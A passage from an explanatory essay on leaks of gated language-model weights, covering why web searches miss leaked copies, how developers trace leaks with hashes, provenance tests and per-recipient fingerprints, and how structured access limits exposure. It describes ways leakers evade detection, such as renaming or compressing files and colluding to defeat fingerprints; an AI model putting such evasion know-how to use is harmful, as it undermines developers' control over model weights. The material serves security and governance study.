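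How strongly a lack of news suggests that no leak happened depends on how likely news of a leak was to spread. Cottier was studying who had access to models like GPT-3, but he only learned in October 2022 that Alpa's website let anyone use OPT-175B. He never established when the site had opened, so he may have heard of it quickly. Even so, the site was public and invited visitors, and a recipient who quietly posted the files would have been harder to notice.

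A web search and a check for news reports probably miss many of the same leaks, because a page that nobody talks about has few links to it, and search engines tend to rank such pages low. If each check misses two thirds of leaks, finding nothing with one lowers an initial 50% probability of a leak to 40%. If the checks missed leaks independently, both together would miss only four ninths, and finding nothing with either would lower the probability to 31%, but it stays at 40% if they miss exactly the same leaks.

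For a private transfer, s is close to zero, because one researcher can give another a disk without creating a page for a search engine to find. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that at least one recipient has passed the weights on privately, and that a web search would reveal 1% of such transfers. A search that found nothing would lower the 80% to 79.8%. Cottier's 60% therefore applies only to publication, and he learned almost nothing from his search about whether approved recipients had shared the model with friends.

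### Repositories that carry the model's name

Searching by name leads to some real pages. One is *OPT-175B-NumPy*, a Hugging Face repository by the user Neko-Institute-of-Science. (NumPy is a software library for working with large tables of numbers.) In October 2024 the repository had a folder called "weights", a licence file and six likes, and its files were more than a year old.

In a short note on Hugging Face, the uploader describes converting OPT-175B to NumPy files on their own hardware. They used about 600 gigabytes of hard disk as a slow substitute for the large amount of memory specified in Alpa's guide. The uploader also refers readers to the licence and recommends FlexGen, a program for running large models on limited hardware.

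Neko-Institute-of-Science's Hugging Face repository looks like a public copy of the gated model OPT-175B, but the page alone doesn't prove that it is one. The file list gives no size for the weights folder, so it doesn't show whether the copy is complete. A small settings file, in which Hugging Face repositories list the large files they store separately, gives an indirect clue. This repository's settings file is 48.8 kilobytes, compared with about 1.5 in a repository with no large files. At 60 to 100 bytes per entry, it would list roughly 500 to 800 large files. OPT-175B has 96 layers with six large tables of weights in each, or 576 tables, so the list is about the right length for a full copy with one table per file, though it doesn't show what the files contain.

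Somebody could fill 576 files with random numbers, or with a damaged copy of the weights, and the page would look the same. To confirm that the weights are genuine, someone would have to download them and either run the model or compare the numbers with a copy from Meta.

The upload date is also uncertain. The last change to the repository was the recommendation of FlexGen, which its developers released in early 2023, so the uploader almost certainly made that change after Cottier's search in 2022. The weights may have gone up earlier. But since the page may not have existed when Cottier searched, there is no good reason to think he overlooked it.

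The page also doesn't show whether the uploader had the right to post the files. They may have been an approved recipient, got the files from one, or had Meta's written consent. Without that consent, the licence terms leave it arguable whether they were allowed to post the files. The repository is not a proven leak. If it is a genuine copy posted without permission, then a recipient, or someone who got the files through one, published OPT-175B by autumn 2023 and hardly anyone noticed.

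The NumPy copy had six likes, more than the great majority of models on Hugging Face. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 audit of licences, counted 1,922,385 models on the site, and only 7.7% had at least one like. Likes also undercount use, since people can download a model without liking it.

A search by name can also mislead by turning up a repository that lacks the model's weights. *opt-175b-hyperparam*, which the user intlsy created in September 2023, has the model's name, a licence and a description, but its files total only 1.38 megabytes. The full weights would be about 250,000 times larger. The files contain the model's settings and its list of word fragments, which a programmer could use to build a model with the same structure but without the trained weights. A page with a matching name on Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, holds code.

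A careless searcher might count all these pages as leaks, so the assumption that a search never raises false alarms holds only if someone checks each result. A searcher can dismiss the settings-only repository in a minute because its files are obviously too small, but checking is slow when the only way to be sure is to download 350 gigabytes.

### How a public copy can escape a search

A web search for the model's name can find the NumPy copy because it uses that name. It could miss a copy that someone had renamed to avoid attention or as a joke.

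In January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that users on 4chan and X noticed its strong results on common tests, including one on which it came close to GPT-4. The model's page gave the same prompt format, the layout for users' requests, as the French company Mistral used. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old model.

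A search for Mistral's name and "download" would have had little chance of finding this copy on the first day, because the repository's title, *miqu-1-70b*, doesn't mention the company. A search by the original model's size would also have failed. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. The leaker, under the username miqudev, had posted compressed versions, which are easier to run, in files ranging from 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes.

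People identified the model because it was unusually good and they were curious about where it came from. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early tests. At the time, some people thought Mistral had leaked it on purpose. The repository had 982 likes about a year later. A renamed copy of OPT-175B would have attracted far less curiosity in 2024, since much smaller models were better by then. Somebody might have downloaded it, found it mediocre and deleted it without wondering where it came from.

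Poor documentation on Hugging Face makes such a copy easier to overlook. According to *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025), over 31% of the models on the site in March 2025 had no model card, the page that describes what a model is. The licence audit found that only 29.6% named the model they were built from. A leaked copy would therefore not stand out for lacking a description.

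Other copies are in places that search engines cover poorly or not at all. llama.garden lists torrents of language models through Nostr, a system for publishing short messages to many independent servers. Anyone can publish a listing, and a general web search may not cover those servers. Users can also report that a torrent has no seeders, meaning that nobody is currently sharing the files. Such a listing is evidence that someone once offered a model, but it leaves a searcher with no files to check.

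Some groups restrict who can download. *LibreAGI* (2026), a Korean-language post on a forum for users of the machine learning software PyTorch, describes a torrent site for models that people can join only by invitation or after a review of their application. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model with only one remaining copy, which rewards them for keeping rare files available. At the end of November 2026, the site's public catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes. All of them came from repositories that anyone could still download from Hugging Face, so the catalogue shows no sign of leaked models. But a similar site could hold a leaked model and not publish a catalogue.

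A search can also miss a leak because the posting has been deleted. The site's members keep copies because an author can delete a repository or make it private at any moment, and the files are then lost unless someone has already downloaded them. If a leaked model is online only for a weekend, a search on Monday finds nothing, even though hundreds of people may have the model. A developer that gets a posting removed quickly may know about the leak, but the removal also takes away the public evidence that others would need to confirm it.

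All this applies only to copies that someone made public. The chance that a single search by name would find such a copy is hard to guess, but one third seems no worse than many other guesses. The chance would be much higher for a model that people were eager to get, because they would share the link widely and journalists would write about it, as happened with LLaMA's torrent.

### Why the leaks that people know about are unusual

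LLaMA and Mistral's model are two of the best-known leaked language models. Both were good enough for hobbyists to want, small enough for many of them to run, and advertised on 4chan. Those same features explain why people heard about the leaks, so these two cases are not good evidence that leaked models are usually like this.

Suppose ten models leak, two of them exciting and eight dull. The public has a 90% chance of hearing about each exciting leak and a 10% chance of hearing about each dull one. On average, people will know of 1.8 exciting leaks and 0.8 dull ones. About 70% of the known leaks will be exciting, although only 20% of all leaks are, and nearly three quarters of all leaks will remain unknown. Someone who studied only the known cases would underestimate how many models leak and overestimate how much a typical leak matters.

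Anyone relying on a web search would probably also misjudge when leaks happen. A model attracts most interest just after its announcement, so people are more likely to notice a leak then. The LLaMA torrent appeared within about a week, but that doesn't show that leaks usually come early, because if the model had first leaked two years later, the leak might have gone unreported.

Thefts are even harder to count. In an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded on 31 March 2022, Rob Wiblin asked Nova DasSarma, who was responsible for computer security at Anthropic, whether anyone had ever stolen a machine learning model. She couldn't think of a case, and added that if there had been any, "it's one of those things where they've kept hush-hush about it."

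A company that loses a model has reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment, worried customers and the risk of telling other criminals that the theft worked. The thief may prefer silence too. DasSarma later suggested that the chip company Nvidia, which had just suffered a well-publicised theft of data, might have had an earlier theft that no one outside the company knew about.

DasSarma may have known of no thefts because there were few, not because they were hidden. Wiblin suggested that people had less reason to steal models because they could often reproduce the work, and DasSarma largely agreed, saying that the data was the valuable part and was already open. Her answer fits both explanations equally well, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The interview also took place a month before Meta announced OPT-175B, when nobody had yet given a model of that class to hundreds of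 outsiders.

Cottier got a similar answer from Jeffrey Ladish, the security researcher who later worried about misuse of LLaMA. The only case Ladish could name was an exercise in which Microsoft's own security testers stole a model by phishing (tricking people into giving access). Real thieves rarely talk about their thefts, but this one became public because the testers worked for Microsoft and were free to discuss it.

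Unilateral publication is harder to conceal than theft because the files have to be where strangers can reach them. DasSarma's remark therefore applies more to stolen copies and private transfers than to public postings. When a public posting goes unnoticed, it is more often because nobody is interested in it, and then it probably adds little to the spread of the model. However, one determined buyer or government could still make good use of such a posting.

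### A better search

Cottier's search took perhaps a minute and was a small part of a large study. A developer, or anyone else who seriously wants to know whether a gated model has leaked, could search much more thoroughly in a few days.

The searcher should decide in advance what would count as a leak. A public posting should count only if the weights are complete and genuine and the developer did not consent. Otherwise, the searcher could easily relax the standard after finding something suggestive, like the NumPy repository, or tighten it after finding something embarrassing.

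The search should then cover the main model and code hosts, including Chinese ones such as Gitee, as well as torrent listings and message boards such as 4chan. Useful search terms include the model's name, its common misspellings, the names of its files, and the names of programs people use to run it. The uploader of the NumPy copy recommended FlexGen, so a search for that program might have led to the repository even if its title had been different.

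File sizes help sort the search results. A complete copy of OPT-175B takes up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, 175 at one byte and 88 at four bits. A repository of a few megabytes cannot contain the model in any of these forms. A matching size is only weak evidence of a leak, because other models are about as large. BLOOM, for example, takes up 329 gigabytes.

A hash is much more specific. It is a short code that a program calculates from a file's entire contents, and changing a single bit gives a completely different code. Hugging Face's page for one piece of a smaller OPT model, *opt-30b / pytorch_model-00001-of-00007.bin*, shows the file's size, 9.79 gigabytes, and its hash under the common SHA-256 standard. A searcher can therefore compare a suspicious file with a known one without downloading either. The forum post on the members-only torrent site used this method, and *LibreAGI*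 reports that the sizes and hashes in all 33 entries matched the originals on Hugging Face.

But those originals were public. For a gated model, only the developer and its approved recipients have the files needed to calculate the correct hashes. The developer could publish the hashes without revealing anything useful about the weights, and anyone could then recognise an exact copy. But this would also help people who want the leaked model, since they could check that a torrent was genuine before downloading it. A developer might therefore prefer to keep the hashes private and search for copies itself.

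The list of hashes must cover every version the developer has sent out. According to the OPT page, that file was replaced with a corrected one, so an early copy would have a different hash from the current version. Hashes identify only exact copies, so if someone converted the 992 original pieces to NumPy files, or compressed them as miqudev did with Mistral's model, the resulting files would not match any hash on the list.

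If someone renames a leaked model, the small settings file that usually accompanies the weights may stay the same. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses these files to fill in missing information about models on Hugging Face, without relying on what the uploader wrote. A searcher could similarly look for any model with 96 layers and the other dimensions of OPT-175B. This search would also find intlsy's repository, which has the settings but no weights, so the searcher would still have to check a repository's size to see whether it could hold the weights. The search would miss a leaked copy if the leaker had deleted or edited the settings.

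The searcher should save dated copies of the results, including empty ones, and record the exact search words, the search engine and how many pages of results they read. An archive can also show what used to be online. The NumPy repository's files can be dated to before October 2023 only because an archive saved a copy of the file list in October 2024, and that copy would still be useful if the uploader deleted the repository.

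An empty result also goes out of date, because the recipients still have the files and could still leak them. It would be sensible to repeat the search every week for the first month or two, when interest is greatest, and a few times a year after that. Repeated searches catch new leaks and postings that are online only briefly, but not copies in places the search doesn't cover.

The searcher can also measure s instead of guessing it. A colleague could put 20 harmless models of their own on various sites, under misleading names and in different formats, without telling the searcher where. If the search finds 12, its sensitivity for copies of this kind is about 60%, though with so few trials the true figure could easily be anywhere from 36% to 81%. By Bayes' rule, a search with 60% sensitivity that finds nothing would lower a 50% chance of a leak to 29%. The test can overstate the search's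 sensitivity to a real leak, because a leaker may share the model in places the colleague wouldn't think of or can't access, such as an invitation-only group.

Even a search this careful cannot rule out a leak, and it would produce some candidates that nobody could confirm or reject from their names, sizes and hashes. Checking whether an unlabelled, converted model is OPT-175B requires testing its weights or behaviour.

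## Tracing a leaked copy

When suspicious weights turn up online, the developer will want to know which model they are and whose copy they came from. It can often identify the model, even years later, by comparing the files with its own. To find the source, it usually needs to have made each recipient's copy different before sending it out.

### Comparing the weights

Hashes can show whether a leaked copy is identical to the original. Presser, who posts as shawwn, downloaded LLaMA from Meta's server and then pointed a torrent program at the files. The program immediately began sharing them, which it does only if every piece matches the hashes in the torrent, so the torrent contained exactly the files Meta was distributing.

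Hashes can't link a leaked copy to the original once someone converts the files, and this happens quickly. Users soon turned the compressed files of Mistral's leaked model back into 16-bit ones. The Hugging Face page *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a larger model that someone then built by stacking three overlapping blocks of the leaked model's layers.

A provenance test looks for similarities that survive changes to a copied model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on the order of the thousands of interchangeable units in each layer of a language model. That order comes from the random numbers the model started with, and training doesn't change it. The test pairs up the units of two models by similarity. If one model derives from the other, each unit will tend to pair with the one in the same position. If the models started from different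 random numbers, the positions of paired units will be unrelated.

Every order is equally likely for unrelated models, so Zhu and colleagues can calculate an exact p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match this well by chance. They compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same structure as Llama-7B and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In their two strongest tests, the p-values were below about 10^−308, too small for the computer to represent. The tests even worked on Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 whose further training was more than a third as long as Llama 2's own. When they trained two models on the same data from different random starts, the tests correctly found no relationship.

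Someone who deliberately rearranges a model's internals can defeat these tests. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a test that still works after such rearrangement and can compare models with different structures. It has no mathematical guarantee against false matches, but it worked as intended on all 141 unrelated pairs of models.

Simpler similarity scores are less dependable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two scores based on the weights fell clearly for some heavily fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, while the score from its own method stayed close to a perfect match. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) matched all 76 derived models in its test to the correct family out of six. That was easier than a real investigation, because every model belonged to one of the six.

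An approved recipient of OPT-175B could check the NumPy repository on Hugging Face by comparing weights, probably without downloading all of it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads small blocks of numbers from fixed positions in the online files. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a compressed copy of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool doesn't cover NumPy files, but the same sampling should work on any format that stores the weights in a known order.

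Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 published models and eight possible parents. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight, and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so it reports an inconclusive result when the estimated probability of a relationship is between 50% and 90%.

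### When only the output is available

A recipient might run a gated model behind a website under another name. Visitors would see only the text it generates, as they did on Alpa's public page, so nobody outside could compare its weights with the original's.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare the models' answers instead. They send random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and count how often both produce the same next word or word fragment. They then check whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with a set of unrelated models. In tests on over 600 models, 90–95% of the matches were correct, and the method found 80–90% of the true parent relationships. Because up to one match in ten was wrong, the method is good enough for choosing which models to investigate but a poor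 basis for accusing someone of a leak.

Zhu and colleagues had less success comparing models' outputs. By their measure, CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two independently trained models. They didn't use a set of unrelated models as a baseline, which may explain some of the disagreement. But Nikolić and colleagues also warn that similar training data can make unrelated models look related. This would be a particular problem with OPT-175B, because a website legitimately running the 66-billion-parameter OPT might appear to be running a leaked copy of the larger model.

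*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model derives from another model, based on the order of the original's training data. A language model assigns slightly higher probability to text from late in its training than to text from earlier. Developers normally shuffle the data, so a model that someone else trained on the same documents should not show this pattern for the original's training order. The tester takes many passages from the original training data, measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether the later passages tend to score higher.

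Researchers tried this test on about 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The p-value was around 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. In the three weakest cases, the fine-tuning that weakened the result had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also exposed a labelling error, since one widely used Pythia model had apparently been trained on a different version of the data from the one in its documentation.

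The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The method also works, less precisely, on a service that returns text without probabilities. Meta could therefore test whether a suspicious website was running OPT-175B if it had kept a record of the training order. An outsider could do so only if Meta disclosed at least part of that order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

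### Marking each recipient's copy

If all 668 recipients have identical files, a leaked copy can't be traced to one recipient from its contents. *ZK-Trace* (2026) distinguishes proving who owns a model from identifying who received a particular copy, which also requires a different identifier in each copy.

After the LLaMA leak, the Center for AI Safety suggested that AI developers could learn from the film industry, which sends critics and award voters advance copies called screeners. Studios began hiding a different mark in each voter's tape. According to the FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement in Connection with Prohibited Release* (2004), investigators found these marks in films circulating online in January 2004. Most of the films had come from tapes sent to the actor Carmine Caridi.

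*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark copies of a language model. The developer writes a list of secret prompts that look like ordinary requests, and gives each a reply that makes sense but that the model would rarely choose. It assigns each recipient a different set of these pairs, records who received which set, and fine-tunes each recipient's copy until it gives the assigned replies. During training, it mixes in ordinary text and keeps the weights close to their original values so the model stays about as capable as before. If a suspect model appears, the developer sends it the secret prompts and counts how many replies match each recipient's set. The developer can do this whether it has the suspect model's files or can only reach the model through a website.

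Nasery and colleagues inserted 24,576 pairs into a model with 8 billion weights without significantly reducing its quality. When they inserted 1,024 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on the data Stanford used to train Alpaca, 77% of the pairs survived. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) used a different method of inserting marks and found that the marks survived compression and, in most of the models tested, fine-tuning.

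To mark OPT-175B this way, Meta would have had to fine-tune the 175-billion-parameter model once for every recipient, and 668 separate copies take up about 234 terabytes. Researchers would also have been studying slightly different models, a problem for a release meant to let them check each other's results. Making small changes directly to the weights takes less work, but the developer then needs the leaked files to read the mark.

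### How long a mark has to be

A mark made of ten yes-or-no bits is enough to give each of 668 recipients a different number, because ten bits allow 1,024 combinations. Each bit could be the presence or absence of one secret pair. But fine-tuning can erase a pair, which changes its bit from yes to no. If the developer had assigned the numbers at random, a single wrong bit would point to another real recipient about 65% of the time. Repeating each bit three times and taking the majority corrects any single error, but makes the mark 30 bits long.

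Marks must be much longer to withstand recipients who combine their copies, because they can interfere with the bits that differ between them. *The Blob* (2020) gives an approximate formula for a long enough mark:

L ≈ (π²/2) × c² × ln(U/P)

L is the number of bits, c is the number of recipients who combine their copies, U is the total number of recipients, and P is the acceptable overall chance of accusing an innocent one. The formula assumes that those who combine copies cannot change the bits on which all their copies agree. With 668 recipients and a 0.1% chance of a false accusation, L is about 265 bits if two recipients combine copies and nearly 600 if three do. Doubling the total number of recipients adds only about 14 bits when two combine copies, so L depends far more on c than on U.

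A developer can make it rare for a mark of this kind to implicate an innocent person, but cannot rule it out. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) cites a proof by Boneh and Shaw that once recipients combine their copies, no binary code can guarantee both that it identifies one of them and that it never implicates anyone else.

Giving every copy different marks isn't enough to trace a leak when recipients work together, as *BlackCATT* (2026) confirmed for models that several parties train together. Nasery and colleagues assign each secret pair to a random subset of the copies, so that any small group of recipients will still have some pairs in common. In their simulation of 2,048 copies, they almost always identified at least one of three recipients working together when each copy contained about 500 pairs. They did not test what happens when a group combines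 its copies and also fine-tunes the result, which a determined group might well do.

### One match among 668

The developer may have to check every recipient, which makes a false match more likely. If a test wrongly matches an innocent recipient once in 1,000 comparisons, the chance of at least one false match among 668 recipients is 1 − 0.999^668, or about 49%.

Even if the test always matches the true source, it will also produce about 0.67 false matches on average. If all the recipients were equally suspect beforehand, a recipient who matches has only a 60% chance of being the source. A developer that stopped checking at the first match could easily accuse the wrong laboratory.

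To keep the overall chance of a false match below 1%, the error rate per comparison must be below about 1 in 66,000. Well-designed marks can achieve this. Suppose the developer picks each secret reply at random from three plausible ones, gives each recipient 100 pairs, and accuses a recipient only if more than 60 replies match. Under a formula from Nasery and colleagues, the chance of a false match is then at most about 1 in 1.5 million per comparison, or below 0.05% across all 668 comparisons. A false match is more likely if the developer sent out unmarked copies and improvises a test after the leak from any accidental differences it can find.

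### Mistral's watermarked model

Mistral had watermarked the model that miqudev posted in January 2024, but the public spent days guessing what the model was. On 31 January, about three days after the files appeared, someone who had tested the model reported that it scored just behind Mistral Medium, one of the company's commercial models, on a common benchmark, and asked whether it was a real leak. The suspicion was reasonable, but unrelated models can get similar scores.

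Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that a customer's employee had leaked the model, which he called "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model" (Dataconomy, 2024). He added that Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2 for a few selected customers (VentureBeat). He also opened a request on the leaked model's Hugging Face page (*Might consider attribution*). His profile on the site (*Arthur Mensch*) lists the request, so it came from his account. He asked for credit and did not demand that anyone remove the files.

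Zhu and colleagues later confirmed Mensch's statement that the leaked model derives from Llama 2. When they compared it with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the p-value was again too small for the computer to represent. For two unrelated models of the same structure, it was above 0.5. But many companies have built on Llama 2, so the evidence that the leaked model was Mistral's is still Mensch's own statement, which outsiders could check only with Mistral's unreleased original.

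Mensch didn't say how Mistral had identified the customer. The watermark may have been different for each customer, or it may only have shown that the model was Mistral's. With so few customers, the company might have found the source by asking them. One user on Hugging Face wondered whether the leaker had removed the watermark by compressing the model. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners a version that was already compressed, which fits Mensch's wording. The leak therefore shows that a developer can watermark a gated model and later trace a leak to a customer, but it doesn't show that Mistral used the watermark to do so.

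### What a link or a mark proves

The LLaMA torrent included a private download link, and Meta could presumably look up who had received it. But the uploader could have deleted the link in seconds, or downloaded the weights through one account and included someone else's link. A mark inside the weights is harder to lose by accident and harder to fake than such a link.

Meta probably did not mark each recipient's copy of LLaMA differently, since Matthew Di Ferrante found that the leaked files matched the version Meta distributed. If he compared them with a copy Meta had sent to someone other than the leaker, and the files were identical, they contained nothing to distinguish one recipient from another.

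Even a perfect mark identifies only the copy, and a private link identifies only the account that received it, so neither shows who leaked the model. Caridi, for example, had not put the films online himself. The FBI found that he had been sending about 60 screeners a year to an acquaintance, William Sprague, and investigators found hundreds of them in Sprague's home, along with copying equipment. Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement (U.S. Department of Justice, 2004). Investigators used the marks to find the right chain of people, but they needed Caridi's cooperation and a search warrant to establish what each person had done.

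A trace can also lead to someone who did nothing wrong. In December 2015, investigators traced a leaked screener of *The Hateful Eight* to Andrew Kosove, a film company executive. According to LAist, an assistant had signed for the disc and Kosove said he had never seen it. Similarly, if someone hacked an honest university's server and its copy of a language model became public, a trace would lead to the university.

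Shared access makes a leak harder to trace. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders had apparently gained use of Claude Mythos Preview, though not its weights, through a contractor's systems. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies, but a security executive told the magazine that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. If a marked copy leaked from a company where many people had access, the developer could trace it to the company but not to the person responsible. If one approved university had given its converted files to another, as the OPT-175B licence apparently allowed, a copy leaked by the second would carry the first one's mark.

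A recipient can also argue that the developer made the incriminating copy, since the developer knows every mark it has issued. Asymmetric fingerprinting, the subject of the 2010 paper on Tardos codes, addresses this by ensuring that the developer never knows a recipient's complete mark. Proving a match in public also reveals the secret prompts, which anyone running a leaked copy can then block. Nasery and colleagues assume that each prompt may work only once, which is one reason they want a model to have room for thousands of them.

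### Whether tracing deters leaks

A mark can deter only people who know about it and expect consequences if the developer identifies them. Caridi kept supplying films even after the studios put identifying marks on every screener to try to catch pirates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Movie Pirate Arrested*. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences later expelled him, and a court ordered him to pay two studios more than $600,000 (Los Angeles Times, 2005).

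Screeners were still leaking more than a decade later, though there might have been more leaks without the marks. A Warner Bros. executive told the newspaper in 2005 that most recipients were honest but "it only takes a few". The language model cases are no more encouraging. Whoever made the LLaMA torrent left a traceable link in it, apparently by mistake, and the employee who leaked Mistral's model either didn't know about the watermark or wasn't deterred by it.

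Accidents and theft also limit what deterrence can achieve. Suppose each of 668 recipients has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model in a year, and half of that risk comes from deliberate publication. If marks prevented nine out of ten deliberate leaks, the yearly chance of at least one leak would fall from 49% to 31%. Marks might also make a laboratory a little more careful with its server and less willing to lend the files to a friend, since any leak would be traced to it. All of these benefits depend on the developer telling recipients about the marks.

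Tracing mainly helps explain a leak after it has happened. Pirated copies of *The Hateful Eight* and *The Revenant* reached more than 1.3 million computers within 24 hours, before investigators had linked *The Hateful Eight* to Kosove's office, according to TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener to Alcon Executive*. A developer that finds the source can still close an unprotected server or refuse to give that recipient the next model.

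## Giving researchers access without giving them the weights

A developer can refuse to give a careless laboratory its next model, but that does nothing about the copy the laboratory already has. The developer can avoid sending out copies by letting researchers work with the model on computers it controls. How much research this prevents depends on what the researchers want to find out.

### Which research needs the files

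In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) sort research by the kind of conclusion a researcher wants to draw. They define a closed model as a service that takes in text and returns text. Such a model is enough to show that some AI system can do a task, or to produce possible solutions that someone can then check.

Measuring how well a model performs is harder, because the company may change the model without changing its name. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A service may also add filters, hidden instructions or a web search to the model, and an outsider can't tell which part produced a result. Zhang and colleagues had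 this difficulty when they compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on hate speech. A researcher with a copy of the weights can keep using the same version and run it without any additions.

Researchers can't directly study a model's internal workings if they can only send it text and read its replies. Even the weights may not be enough, since some of this work also requires the training data or code.

A developer's service can let a researcher examine a model's internals without giving them its files. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Researchers testing what a model can do often needed only to send prompts and read the answers, preferably after fine-tuning the model. Those studying a model's internal workings often needed to both observe and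 change the numbers inside it. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API" that gives trusted researchers only the access their projects require. It would offer fine-tuning, stable model versions, families of related models, and the scores a model gives each possible next word.

Their proposal builds on structured access, a term Toby Shevlane defined in 2022. Under his definition, the developer's controls must stop users from doing harm with the model and from getting around the controls by modifying or reproducing it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) counts the release of OPT-175B as structured access, but that release doesn't meet Shevlane's definition because every recipient had the files and could modify or copy them.

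### Four ways to provide access

| Arrangement | What researchers can do | Who could leak the weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online service | Test the model's behaviour | The developer's staff, or an intruder on its systems | Computing time for each request |
| Service with internals or fine-tuning | Measure more precisely, adapt the model, study some of its workings | The same people, and perhaps a user who reconstructs part of the model | Building and securing the extra functions |
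| Work on the developer's or a trusted host's computers | Nearly everything the files allow | The same people, the host's staff, and visitors who defeat the controls | Supervision and staff time |
| Weights for a few partners | Everything the files allow | Any partner | Negotiation, and hardware for each partner |

An ordinary online service is the cheapest form of access for researchers because they need no hardware of their own. Lavinda's *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programmes that offered academics access to AI models or computing power in September 2026. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, gives researchers API credits to use within a year. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. A careless recipient might share a password, but the developer can close the account, and nobody is left with a copy of the model. Users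 can still imitate some of the model's behaviour, as Taori and colleagues did when they trained Alpaca on answers from one of OpenAI's models.

Some services let users adapt a model without receiving its weights. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, has let customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o. The customer supplies examples, the service trains an adapted version, and the customer sends text to that version. A research service could similarly run a researcher's experiment on a gated model and return the model's intermediate values.

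Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access reveals more about the model. A user who sees its next-word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. A user with full access to its internal values might even recover some of the weights. This would take skill and many requests, so it is a much smaller danger than sending out the whole model.

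Researchers can also work at the developer's offices, or on a secure computer that a trusted host runs. They could use almost any method on the weights but would have no permitted way to remove them. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts that close automatically, records of every file someone opens, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "clean rooms" for isolated environments where people can analyse sensitive material with less risk of exposing it.

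A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, could protect the weights without anyone having to travel. But current versions require all parties to be online at the same time, and the tools are still inefficient for very large calculations. This kind of access seems to be uncommon. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues matched full access to a model's internals with the processes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls "more innovative", which go beyond current best practice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators can only send text to a model and read its replies.

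Finally, a developer can give the weights to a few partners, much as the Apertus project did in 2026 with the 15 organisations that tested its models before release. With so few partners, the developer can know each one and negotiate terms with it.

### GPT-2's four partners and the replica

In 2019, OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3, from smallest to largest because it worried that people would use the model to write fake news or impersonate others. The version with 124 million weights came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, came out in November.

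*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) names four institutions that studied the larger versions of GPT-2: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. OpenAI gave partners the model under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text, or both. It did not specify which partners got which, so fewer than four may have held the weights.

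Some of their projects hardly needed the weights. Cornell surveyed people about how credible they found GPT-2's text, which required only samples. Texas studied how easily software could detect the model's text after fine-tuning, and the Middlebury centre fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. Both needed a way to fine-tune the model, but a service that offered fine-tuning might have been enough.

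The agreement was far stricter than Meta's licence for OPT-175B. It expressly forbade partners from giving the model to third parties, set no limit on their liability, and ended with the evaluation period. Partners had to report on their research every four weeks and submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

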